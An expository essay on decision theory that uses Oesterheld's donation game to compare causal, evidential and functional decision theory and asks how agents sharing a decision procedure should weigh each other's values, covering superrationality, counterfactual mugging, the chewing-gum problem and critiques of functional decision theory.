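# Whose values an agent should promote when other agents share its decision procedure

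## The problem, and how three decision theories answer it

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose. An agent is anything that picks between options by weighing them against what it wants, such as a person, a firm, or perhaps a computer program. Much of the field deals with choices that involve no other agents, such as whether to take an umbrella. Other agents complicate the choice, most unusually when they share the agent's decision procedure, which is the method it uses to get from beliefs and values to a choice. The conclusion that any one of them reaches is then evidence of what the rest will conclude, even if they never meet.

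Some philosophers and computer scientists think a rational agent should act on that clue. If they are right, an agent can have good reason to spend effort on things that other agents care about and it does not. By helping them, it makes it more likely that agents who think as it does are helping with what it wants. It is harder to say whose values the agent should promote in this way, and how much it should give up to do so.

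### The donation game

Caspar Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), bases the argument on a game in which a game master writes to 20 people. Each must answer C or D without consulting the others. Answering C gives every other player $2, while answering D gives the player herself $5. They play once, and each player cares only about her own bank balance. The game master also tells the players that they were picked because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one.

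What a player earns depends on her own letter and on how many of the other 19 give. Call that number *k*.

| | All 19 others give | *k* others give | No other gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives | $38 | $2*k* | $0 |
| She keeps | $43 | $2*k* + $5 | $5 |

If everyone gives, each player collects 19 × $2 = $38. If nobody does, each keeps her own $5. A player does best if she keeps her $5 while the other 19 give, which leaves her with $43, and worst if she alone gives, which leaves her with nothing. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by keeping than by giving, yet all 20 end up with far less if everyone keeps than if everyone gives. This is a 20-player prisoner's dilemma.

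### Why a causal decision theorist keeps the $5

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best. A player who follows CDT reasons that her letter cannot reach the others before they choose, so she cannot affect *k*. The table shows that keeping beats giving by $5 for every value of *k*, so she keeps. If the other 19 players also follow CDT, they keep for the same reason, and everyone ends up with $5. Even if she foresees this, she still keeps, because foreseeing the others' choices doesn't let her change them.

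Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put CDT and its two main rivals into one notation, which makes the differences easy to see. Let *V* be the value of the outcome to the agent, *a* an act open to her, *x* what she has observed so far, and E the expected value. A CDT agent picks the act *a* with the highest

E(*V* | do(act = *a*), *x*)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting the act to *a*, recomputing everything the act causes, and leaving everything else unchanged. Her act doesn't cause the other players' letters, so the expected *k* is the same whichever act she considers.

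### Why an evidential decision theorist gives

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that, once known to be done, makes the best outcome most to be expected. The formula is the same with the "do" removed:

E(*V* | act = *a*, *x*)

With that small deletion, the agent treats her own choice as evidence about everything correlated with it, including the choices of people who think as she does. Suppose each other player gives with probability *q* if she gives and with probability *r* if she keeps. Giving is then worth 38*q* dollars to her, and keeping is worth 38*r* + 5 dollars. She should give when *q* − *r* is more than 5/38, or about 0.13.

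The difference *q* − *r* is the strength of correlation between her choice and another player's. It is zero between strangers with nothing in common, and EDT and CDT then lead to the same choice. It is 1 between exact copies who choose in identical rooms, so she compares $38 with $5. It is close to 1 between near-copies. Oesterheld imagines players who differ in a lost childhood memory or in their skill at basketball, or who read the letter in different fonts. He argues that the correlation remains strong as long as such differences do not affect their reasoning.

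The threshold of 0.13 is far below the correlation between perfect copies, and it depends heavily on the number of players. With three players, giving never pays, even among perfect copies, because each player gets $4 if all three give and $5 if all three keep. With a thousand players, a correlation of about 0.0025 is enough.

### Why a functional decision theorist gives

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the youngest of the three. Yudkowsky and Soares, who worked it out at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask the agent to think of her choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, one that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. She then chooses the output that is best, given that everything computing the same function gives the same output. In symbols, she picks the *a* with the highest

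E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

Here *P* stands for her beliefs and *G* for her map of what depends on what. Like CDT, FDT uses "do", but applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure instead of her physical action. An FDT agent imagines changing that output and considers the effects everywhere the procedure is running.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of what the other shows, because both are computing the same sum. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds when two processes compute the same function, so that if one had given a different output, the other would have too.

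Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and know that they reason alike. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her twin gets nothing. CDT agents defect to gain the extra $1,000, so each ends up with only $1,000. An FDT agent recognizes that she and her twin are going through a single course of reasoning, and asks which conclusion would be best. She gets $1,000,000 if it ends in cooperation, so she cooperates.

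The same holds in the donation game. When all 20 players compute one function, the only possible payoffs are $38 and $5, since $43 and $0 would require the function to give two answers to the same question. Oesterheld argues against the rule "everyone gives except me" using a player called Dennis, who would like the rational policy to be that everyone cooperates except people called Dennis. His reasons for that exemption don't matter to the other players, but they each want an exemption of their own, so if Dennis acts on his wish, he should expect them to act on theirs.

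A defender of CDT will still object that every giver in any finished pile of replies has thrown away $5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this objection already assumes CDT, because changing one letter in the pile while holding the others fixed assumes that the letters are not linked, which is the point in dispute. They would rather compare theories by how rich their followers become, but causal decision theorists reply that such games simply reward irrational people. The dispute is old, and CDT has serious support. The twin dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would leave a visible $1,000 behind. In a survey of professional philosophers published in 2014, which Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking the $1,000 as well, as CDT requires, and about 20% favoured leaving it.

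### What separates FDT from EDT

An EDT player and an FDT player both give, for somewhat different reasons. EDT counts every correlation between the act and the world, while FDT counts only those that run through the output of the decision procedure. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the Parisian owner had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so Yudkowsky and Soares find no subjunctive dependence between the colours. They think EDT goes wrong by counting matches like this.

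FDT has its own drawback. A function's output on a given input is logically necessary, so to weigh her options, the FDT agent must ask what the world would be like if a logical truth were false. This is rather like asking what else would change if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum. Soares and Levinstein (2017) concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that there is no full theory of such suppositions, or of when two different algorithms are similar enough to count as one. This does no harm when copies are exact, but an agent is likely to have only near-copies, and for those the FDT formula has no rule for filling in *G*, its map of what depends on what. The EDT agent needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, though she still has to find the right ones.

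### Copies with one goal, and agents with different goals

So far, each player has wanted money in her own account. The puzzle disappears if the 20 players are copies who all want the total paid out to the group to be as large as possible. Giving adds 19 × $2 = $38 to the total and keeping adds $5, so each player gives. She would also give among strangers, or after hearing that everyone else had kept. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend giving. Copies who share one impartial goal have nothing to trade, because they all want the same things. Oesterheld therefore sees no need to cooperate with close copies who share one's values, though such agents may still have to coordinate.

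When the players have separate bank accounts again, they share a procedure but want different things. This is true even of atom-for-atom copies, because each wants "my balance" to go up, and "my balance" refers to a different account for each of the 20 players. An agent faces the question of whose values to promote only now, when helping others means giving up something she values.

Money stands in here for any goal. Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where very little is left. She can keep reducing what remains, which raises her own utility by 1, or build a flourishing society of artists and scientists, which raises the utility of agents elsewhere who value such things by 100. (He grants that comparing utilities between agents is difficult.) A distant agent cares about art and interesting lives. Her world already has most of what she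 wants, but it also holds a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. Neither agent can affect the other. But if they reason alike, the suffering-reducer who builds the society has reason to expect that the art-lover is relieving suffering, and both are better off by their own values.

On this argument, neither of them has come to care about what the other cares about. A player who gives in the donation game still wants only more money in her own account, and the other players' gains are her means to it. Her final values, the things she wants for their own sake, have not changed. Valuing others' gains only as a means leads to different choices from valuing them for their own sake once the players' decisions are no longer correlated. Oesterheld imagines a donation game against 19 people who mock this way of reasoning whenever they can. A player who gave only as a means now has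 no reason to give, whereas a player who had come to value the others' balances as much as her own would still give, because doing so adds $38 to their accounts.

Oesterheld recommends that agents who share a decision procedure act on a compromise utility function, a weighted sum of what all of them want. An agent who did so in every decision would look from the outside very much like one who cared about what the others want, but she would be ready to stop if she learned that nobody else's choices were correlated with hers.

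### Deciding before the news comes in

Oesterheld also uses the donation game to examine what an agent should do with information, by adding a postal clerk. A player arrives at the post office with a C on her postcard. The clerk, who has bet on these games for years and almost never loses, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will keep and one will give. Giving would now bring her $2 and keeping $7. Because she already has better evidence about the others, her own choice is no longer evidence about what they will do, so an EDT player changes her letter to D. She later learns that every player got a similar tip. They all reasoned as she did, so the reliable information made the whole group poorer.

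The standard example of harmful knowledge is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A perfectly honest predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays her $10,000 if she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying would only lose her $100, because she can no longer win the prize.

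The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* records that agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay. An agent who follows updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, pays. She acts on the policy she would have chosen before learning her own position or luck. She still responds to what she learns. If she bites into an apple and it tastes foul, she throws it away, because she would have planned to do that with a foul apple. Her behaviour differs only in the rare cases where how someone treats her, or what someone else chooses, depends on what she would do in circumstances that never came about.

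FDT builds this feature into its formula by making the observation *x* an input to the function instead of a fact the agent conditions on. So when Omega asks for the money, the FDT agent weighs what follows if her procedure answers "pay" to that request, including the $10,000 on heads. EDT as written above lacks the feature, but one can add it. Oesterheld argues that an agent who reasons from correlations would, given the chance, commit to ignoring harmful news of this kind, and should therefore act as if she had. In the post office, that means mailing the C. If the players settle on such a policy before they hear any forecast, a prediction that everyone will keep can no longer be self-fulfilling.

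CDT agents sometimes have a reason to commit to giving. Suppose that a CDT agent learns in the evening that someone will copy her overnight and make her play against the copies in the morning. She will commit to giving, because a commitment she makes before the copying will cause her copies to give too. She cannot influence agents who already exist and do not descend from her in this way, so the method does not work with anyone in a distant part of the universe.

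A reader of Nesov's post soon challenged the case for paying by inventing a rival predictor, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If *p* is the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Others in the discussion objected that the agent has actually met Omega and has no reason to expect No-mega. That is a fair reply about likelihoods, but it leaves open how much of her knowledge the updateless agent should set aside before choosing her policy, and which possibilities she should then count. The $4,950 expected gain from paying depends on both.

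### Where the idea comes from

The argument predates most of these terms. The philosopher Lawrence Davis argued in 1977 and again in 1985 that, under certain conditions, it is rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) examines his argument. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named the idea superrationality in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes writing to 20 friends and asking each to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that would apply against all the others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.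 Hofstadter argued that if reasoning dictates an answer, it must dictate the same answer to everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different states both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Each player should therefore ask which uniform result she prefers. He called thinkers superrational if they rely on one another's rationality, and on one another's relying on it, and so on without end.

Hofstadter had hoped his friends would cooperate, but fourteen defected and only six cooperated, which gave the defectors $43 each and the cooperators $15. Some of the six had motives unrelated to symmetry. One did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and another flipped a coin. Hofstadter was arguing about what ideal reasoners should do, so the result does not refute him, but it suggests that intelligent people's choices are not reliably correlated, at least when they have not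 thought about the argument before. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similar decision procedures rather than from common rationality, partly because there is usually no authority to certify that everyone is rational.

The computer scientist Gary Drescher discussed related problems in *Good and Real* (2006) and tried to derive morality from them. Yudkowsky and Soares count him among the forerunners of FDT. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of Dai's updateless theory and a successor to the "timeless decision theory" that Yudkowsky set out in 2010. They presented their paper at a workshop in 2017 and published the journal version, as Levinstein and Soares, in 2020.

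In 2017, Oesterheld applied superrationality on a much larger scale. He thinks it has few uses on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. But a large enough universe, or a multiverse, should contain a great many agents who reason in similar ways, want different things, and can never communicate. He called cooperation with them multiverse-wide superrationality, and he took no side between the non-causal decision theories that support it. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that did some of the work on ECL along with its predecessor, says in its *Overview* of the literature that ECL is not among its current priorities.

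## How to judge which agents' choices go with one's own

An agent who accepts the argument so far still has to work out which other agents it covers. In the donation game, the game master told the players that they thought alike. In ordinary life no one tells an agent this, so she has to judge from what she knows about the others and about her own reasoning. FDT and EDT use different tests, and both work well for exact copies. The less the other agent resembles her, the more the answer depends on judgments that neither theory explains how to make.

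### The two tests

An FDT agent asks whether the other agent's choice is the output of the same function as her own. If it is, she treats that output as what she is choosing and expects the other's choice to change with hers. Otherwise, she holds the other's choice fixed, as a CDT agent would. The two agents can have quite different designs. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that two differently built calculators give the same sum as long as both work. The agents don't need a common history either. Two species could arrive at the same decision theory independently, just as humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe could each discover arithmetic and build calculators. The agents' choices also remain linked despite some unreliability, as the calculators' outputs would despite a small chance that a cosmic ray corrupts one of them.

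An EDT agent doesn't have to find a shared function. She only has to estimate the strength of correlation between their choices. A simple model shows what this involves. Suppose there is a chance *s* that whatever reasoning settles her choice also settles the other agent's, and that otherwise the other cooperates with some fixed probability *b*. If she cooperates, the other cooperates with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*b*. If she defects, the probability is (1 − *s*)*b*. The difference, which is the strength of correlation, is *s*, whatever *b* may be. So she doesn't need to know how cooperative the other agent is in general, only how likely it is that the two of them are deciding on the same grounds. (The model assumes that this chance is the same whichever way she decides.)

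The correlation that matters to an EDT agent comes from her own uncertainty about what she and the others will conclude, so she can't work out *s* from a record of past decisions. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents kept making the same decision, their decisions would be uncorrelated in the resulting data, because neither would ever vary. Yet someone who didn't know their habits and saw one of them cooperate would rightly expect the other to cooperate too.

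That uncertainty has to include her own choice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an EDT agent is certain she will cooperate, she can't work out what to expect if she defects, because she would be conditioning on something with probability zero. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, replies that many theorists hold that such values are defined. Even if he is right, an agent who knows her own decision in advance learns little from making it.

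### From exact copies to strangers

Suppose the other agent is an exact copy in an identical room, and neither uses a random device. An FDT agent concludes that both are running the same function on the same input, so there is only one choice to make. An EDT agent concludes that the link between their choices has a strength of 1.

Even small differences between an agent and her copy require judgment. If her room is red and the copy's is blue, they have observed different things, and in FDT an observation is an input to the function. The colours shouldn't matter, because every step of the reasoning remains valid if "red" and "blue" are swapped. But the agent has to recognise that the difference is irrelevant before she can treat the copy's choice as her own.

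With a near copy, the EDT agent can lower her estimate of how strongly their choices correlate. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that some lost memory would lead the other to reason on different grounds, the strength of correlation is about 0.95. The FDT agent has no comparable way to adjust for such differences. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an imperfect model of an agent weakens the dependence without removing it, but they give no method for working out how much remains.

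Strangers who accept the same theory matter most to anyone who hopes to cooperate with distant agents, but FDT links their choices to one's own less readily than it first appears to. In FDT's formula, an agent imagines changing the output of her procedure for her own beliefs, her own map of what depends on what, and her own observations. A stranger on another planet may use the same procedure with different beliefs and observations. The two are then like identical calculators working on different sums, where knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the other. To count the stranger's choice as linked to hers, the FDT agent needs some reason to think that the two problems involve the same steps.

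Schwarz raises a version of this difficulty. Suppose that FDT recommends one act in one problem and a different act in another. When an agent supposes that FDT had recommended something else in the first problem, may she hold its recommendation in the second fixed? If she may not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing some other act in some other kind of problem. If she always may, her choice is no longer linked to the choice of any stranger whose situation differs from hers in any relevant way. A sensible answer must lie between these two, but FDT doesn't yet specify where.

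An EDT agent can still estimate how strongly other agents' choices correlate with her own. Oesterheld imagines someone who thinks that about 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered cooperating across the universe decide to do it. If she learns that one of them, picked at random, cooperates, she should raise her estimate, even if only slightly. Her own decision to cooperate is the same kind of evidence, so her choice is positively correlated with theirs. The correlation is probably small, because agents who all follow EDT can still assign conditional probabilities very differently. Oesterheld thinks that a small correlation is enough when there are very many agents. If her choice raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, she can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

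A stranger who rejects the theory may be a committed CDT agent, who keeps her $5 in the donation game whatever anyone else concludes about correlations. An FDT agent therefore treats her choice as fixed, and an EDT agent finds a correlation strength of about zero. But she may still share some other line of reasoning with either of them. If she and the other agent would both give to the other players out of ordinary kindness, one of them giving is evidence that the other will, even though neither is thinking about decision theory.

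| The other agent | FDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, same situation | One function and one input, so one choice | Strength of 1 |
| Near copy | Linked if the differences play no part in the reasoning; otherwise no clear rule | Strength somewhat below 1 |
| Stranger who accepts the theory | Linked only if her problem leads through the same steps | Probably small and positive |
| Stranger who rejects the theory | Not linked | About 0, unless the two share some other reason |

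### What an act done for a reason reveals

Oesterheld states the general rule behind all four cases. If an agent does something only for a particular reason, her act gives her no evidence about the choices of agents who don't know or care about that reason.

People apply the rule every day without noticing. In his example, Anna hurts her right arm, bandages it with her left hand and calls a doctor, who comes to examine it. A few days later, Bob hurts his left arm. Nobody who saw Anna's accident expects Bob to bandage his right arm, or a doctor to visit Anna again. They expect Bob to act for the same reason Anna did, with the details changed to fit his circumstances. Anna can judge this even better because she knows why she acted, so she doesn't conclude from bandaging her arm that people in general are likely to bandage things.

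Likewise, an agent who cooperates because her choice is evidence about other agents learns something about those who are open to that reasoning, but nothing about the 19 people in Oesterheld's example who make fun of it. Those people may be just as intelligent as she is and agree with her about everything else.

The correlated agents should also include people who have not yet made up their minds about the theory, as long as the same considerations would move them. If someone weighs the argument for the first time and it persuades her, this is some evidence that it also persuades others who start from where she did.

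The rule also explains why Dennis could not exempt only himself from giving. His reason for not giving does not depend on his being Dennis, so every other player has it too.

Dennis's reason could also be described as "exempt Dennis" instead of "exempt myself". Oesterheld compares the problem of choosing a description to a difficulty in Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant asked people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow, but an act falls under many principles, depending on how one describes it. Oesterheld thinks that nobody knows exactly how to find the right one. He is more hopeful about correlations, because what an act is evidence for should follow from a correct account of how to form beliefs and make decisions. No complete account exists, and he concedes that the answers it gave would probably depend on the beliefs an agent starts with.

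### What the agent already knows

Evidence about the others can weaken or remove the correlation, as the postal clerk's tip did in the previous section. What the clerk says doesn't matter. Oesterheld observes that if the clerk had told all the players that everyone else was giving, each would still have done better to keep. An EDT agent therefore has to estimate how strong the correlation is given everything she knows, not just how similar the other agents are to her.

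Oesterheld suspects that many people would not cooperate in such games partly because they have a working model of human psychology. They quickly form a view of what the others will do, so their own choice then gives them little further evidence. Greater similarity therefore doesn't always mean stronger correlation. A person may reason much more like her neighbour than like an alien, but if she knows the neighbour's habits well, she may learn more about the alien from her own choice.

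FDT agents treat such knowledge differently. Schwarz gives the example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that having them would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. He would rather exist in misery than not at all, so FDT recommends having children. An EDT agent who takes his own existence as given would reason that he already knows what his father chose, so his own choice can't be evidence about it.

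Schwarz counts this as a case in which FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents. A reader objected that a line of ancestors who all reasoned this way would need a first member, who would have had no such reason to become a parent. Schwarz replied that he never meant the link between generations to be perfect, so the story is possible. Whoever is right, the example shows that an FDT agent's correlated agents can include people whose choices she can already observe, and even people who are dead. An updateless EDT agent will also count some of these people as correlated with her.

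### The chewing-gum problem

Critics of EDT often argue that it makes agents respond to the wrong correlations. Oesterheld examines this objection using a problem that Yudkowsky devised. In the problem, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of those who don't. A later study finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene called CGTA, and reports how many people die in each group.

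| | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Gum protects people with and without the gene. Chewers die more often only because the gene makes people both prone to abscesses and inclined to chew. It seems obvious that a person who has read both studies should chew. But if she bases her decision on the overall correlation, she will treat chewing as evidence that she has the gene, and she will abstain.

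An FDT agent chews, because her gene doesn't compute her decision function, so when she imagines that function giving another answer, her genes stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking which binding commitments a CDT agent would make in advance. The CDT agent would commit to leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem if the predictor hadn't studied her yet, because her commitment would cause the predictor to fill the closed box. She would not commit to giving up a harmless pleasure that merely shares a cause with a disease, because the commitment wouldn't make her any healthier.

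An EDT agent may also be able to ignore the gene. The people in the study presumably didn't know that gum protects against abscesses, so the gene must have worked by giving them a taste for gum. Someone who abstains after reading the studies and doing an EDT calculation has a reason that the people in the study did not have. Oesterheld compares her to a person who sees wet grass and knows that the sprinkler has been on. The sprinkler explains the wet grass, so the grass is no longer evidence of rain. Similarly, the calculation explains her choice, so her choice is only weak evidence about her genes. Schwarz adds that defenders of EDT such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued that any medical case in which the theory goes wrong would have to be highly unusual.

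This defence can prove too much. If an agent can remove the correlation with her genes by noticing what inclines her one way, perhaps she can remove the correlation with her twin as well. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the philosopher Ellery Eells's well-known version of the defence leads EDT agents to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent who wants to chew gum and also cooperate with her twin needs a difference between the cases. The most promising one is that she can feel a craving before she decides, but she cannot see the conclusion of her reasoning, on which her twin's choice depends, until she has finished it. If she could detect an earlier sign that determined both choices, the correlation with her twin would disappear too.

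### Whether "the same function" means anything

FDT handles the chewing-gum problem easily because it separates the correlations that run through a shared function from all the others. Its critics doubt that anyone can make this distinction. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), asks the reader to imagine an ordinary calculator and a foreign one. The foreign one puts a minus sign in front of every answer we would expect to be positive and omits it from every answer we would expect to be negative. If a minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the result, so the two compute different functions. If foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing about the machines themselves determines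 which description is correct. What an FDT agent ought to do would then depend on how somebody chose to interpret the outputs.

He also warns of the opposite problem. On most accounts, a physical system runs a program as long as there is some way to match its physical states to the program's steps, and there are usually many ways. Some process in the American economy might happen to match an agent's decision procedure. When she imagined her procedure giving a different answer, she would then have to imagine a different economy too, although the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

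MacAskill also objects that people can predict an agent without running anything like her procedure. If Scots tend to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take it, a predictor can beat chance by asking where the player comes from. An FDT agent would apparently treat this as a statistical regularity and take both boxes. A long series of intermediate cases connects this kind of prediction to a full simulation of the player, and somewhere in that series a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's advice. A similar series connects an agent's exact copy to a complete stranger.

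Abram Demski, who defends decision theories of this kind, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that every theory has sharp thresholds, because a tiny change in expected value can always make a different act the best one. This answers only part of the complaint, because at an ordinary threshold the two acts are almost equally good. In the donation game, however, an FDT agent who counts all the other players as linked to her gains $33 by giving, while one who counts none of them loses $5. The theory needs degrees of dependence to smooth out that jump.

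Demski suggests how such degrees might arise. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale is part of why one Scottish player takes both boxes. If her procedure had given a different answer, those 10% might have answered differently too. Nationality would then give the predictor a weak link to her procedure after all. This suggestion relies on knowing what would have been different if her procedure had given another answer, and critics of FDT deny that there is any fact about this.

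Schwarz's explanation is that FDT asks the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do this too in proofs by contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive an absurdity. But anything follows from a contradiction, so an FDT agent who reasoned this way could conclude both that her twin would defect if she did and that her twin would cooperate. Her probabilities would also be incoherent, because she would have to be certain of the basic truths of arithmetic while rejecting something that follows from them. MacAskill similarly argues that a world in which 6288 and 1048 had a different sum might not even contain atoms, because the laws of nature depend on mathematics.

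Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a technical problem. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. An agent who is still deliberating is in a similar position, since she doesn't yet know what her function returns. But the comparison shows only that people have useful habits for reasoning about unsettled mathematics. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out the structure of subjunctive dependence may be the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

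Demski thinks that CDT has the same problem, though less obviously. If physics is ultimately just mathematics, then imagining that an agent had acted differently also means imagining that a mathematical truth was false. Schwarz rejects a similar charge that Yudkowsky and Soares make against CDT. When a CDT agent considers taking one box, he says, she imagines an ordinary possibility in which her decision function tells her to take one box. He wonders why an FDT agent can't likewise suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, since being that kind of agent is neither logically necessary nor logically impossible.

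A defender of FDT could also give up on impossible worlds and define the link through information. On this view, another agent's choice depends on the same function as hers if learning her own output would help her work out the other's. This handles the foreign calculator, because anyone who knows what one machine shows can find the other's answer by switching the sign. But the chewing-gum gene may also pass this test, since learning that her procedure's output is to chew could be evidence that she has the gene. To exclude the gene, the defender has to explain why some informative links count and others don't, which is what the definition was meant to do. Otherwise, FDT becomes a kind of updateless EDT.

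The dispute continues. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a July 2026 essay by a self-described academic decision theorist, accepts that FDT may be poorly defined but argues that well-defined variants can achieve its aims. Demski mentions simplified models that do give definite answers, in which an agent considers only what she can prove to follow from each of her possible outputs. For now, FDT is clearest about exact copies, with whom an agent has least reason to trade. For anyone else, she will have to rely on estimates like those of EDT.

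### Whether correlations depend on who is estimating them

Demski suggests that the suppositions FDT needs may be subjective, as many people think probabilities are. A similar worry applies to EDT. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, but there may be no way to check them in the cases that matter here.

Suppose a player in the donation game believes each of the others will give with probability 0.60 if she gives and 0.50 if she keeps. The strength of correlation is 0.10, below the threshold of 0.13, so she keeps. About half of the others give, as she expected. A friend tells her that the 0.60 should have been 0.80 and that she should have given. Because she kept, neither can prove the other wrong about what the others would have done if she had given.

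All reasoning about what would have happened has this feature to some extent, but experiments often help. A doctor who wants to know how patients would have fared without a drug can withhold it from similar patients. A computer program, by contrast, gives only one output for a given input, and mathematics determines which one. Two reasoners might learn to predict such outputs equally well and still disagree about what one program's output would show about another's, because experience does much less to correct their views about outputs that never occur than their predictions about outputs that do.

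Two agents can fail to cooperate because they disagree about whether their choices are strongly correlated, even if their beliefs about everything testable are equally accurate. Suppose one agent thinks her choice is strongly correlated with a stranger's, but the stranger thinks it isn't and so defects. If the first agent foresees this, she should defect too, and both lose the gains from cooperating. They may never discover the mistake, because each has made a prediction about a case that didn't arise. Even if they could talk, a promise such as "I will cooperate if you do" might not help, since each would have to judge what the other's words are evidence of.

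An agent could try to collect the missing evidence by occasionally cooperating at random and seeing what the others do. This might help people who meet repeatedly. But by Oesterheld's rule about reasons, an act she picks at random reveals little about what other agents conclude when they reason. She can't run the test at all with agents in distant parts of the universe, because she will never find out what any of them chose. This means she can't check even her prediction about the case that does occur.

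Some estimates are still better than others. Anyone who doubted that a near copy would reach the same conclusion would also make bad predictions about things she can check, such as whether two copies of a program print the same result. The habits of thought that work best for predicting real mathematics may also lead capable reasoners to similar views on questions they can't check. It is unknown how far their views would converge, but an agent who relies on correlations with distant strangers has to rely on that convergence too.

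### Negative correlation

If some agents tended to do the opposite of what she does, her cooperation would make theirs less likely, which could be worse than if they took no notice of her reasoning. Oesterheld doubts that there are many such agents. They would have to reason much as she does and then reverse the conclusion, and he sees no reason why evolution would favour that.

Oesterheld argues that an agent can't make others cooperate by turning herself into someone who always does the opposite of what they do and then defecting. Once she has changed, her new procedure determines her choice, so she can't use that choice to fix theirs. He compares her to someone who commits to naming the 100th digit of π and then says "6" in the hope of making the digit a 6. If her choice was uncorrelated with the others' to begin with, changing herself gains her nothing over simply defecting. If it was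 positively correlated, she should expect the others to try the same trick, and so expect more defection overall.

There is also a mathematical limit on how much negative correlation a group can contain. If Anna always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carla, then Anna and Carla always do the same thing. To put a number on the limit, write 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. The covariance of two agents' choices, which measures how far they vary together, then lies between −1/4 and 1/4. Oesterheld states that among *n* agents, the average covariance between pairs cannot fall below

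−1 / (4(*n* − 1))

The variance of the total number of cooperators equals the sum of the *n* individual variances plus the covariances of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. No individual variance can be greater than 1/4, and the total variance cannot be negative. If *c* is the average covariance, then *n*/4 + *n*(*n* − 1)*c* must be at least zero, so *c* must be at least −1/(4(*n* − 1)). This lower limit is −1/76, or about −0.013, for the 20 players of the donation game. The highest possible average covariance is 0.25.

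If all the agents are equally likely to cooperate, this limit means that the average strength of correlation can be no lower than −1/(*n* − 1). An average agent should therefore expect at most one fewer cooperator among all the others, however many there are, if she cooperates than if she defects. With positive correlation, she could expect up to *n* − 1 more. In the donation game, giving could cost an average player up to $7 (the $5 she passes up and the $2 she would have received from one more giver) or gain her up to $33.

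Oesterheld cautiously concludes from this that an agent who doesn't know whether her correlations are positive or negative has more to gain from acting as if they are positive, because her choice matters little otherwise. He grants that this depends on how likely she thinks each pattern of correlations is. The limit also applies only to averages. If 19 players all think alike and the 20th always reverses their conclusion, the average covariance is still strongly positive, but the 20th player has a perfect negative correlation with everyone else. An agent with good reason to think she is the odd one out therefore can't rely on the average.

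### How people choose

Experiments can help show whether human choices are correlated in this way. Hofstadter's friends split 14 to 6 in favour of defecting, which rules out a perfect correlation, since that would have produced 20 identical answers. But a single round can't distinguish a weak correlation from none, and in a game of that size even a weak one might make cooperation worthwhile.

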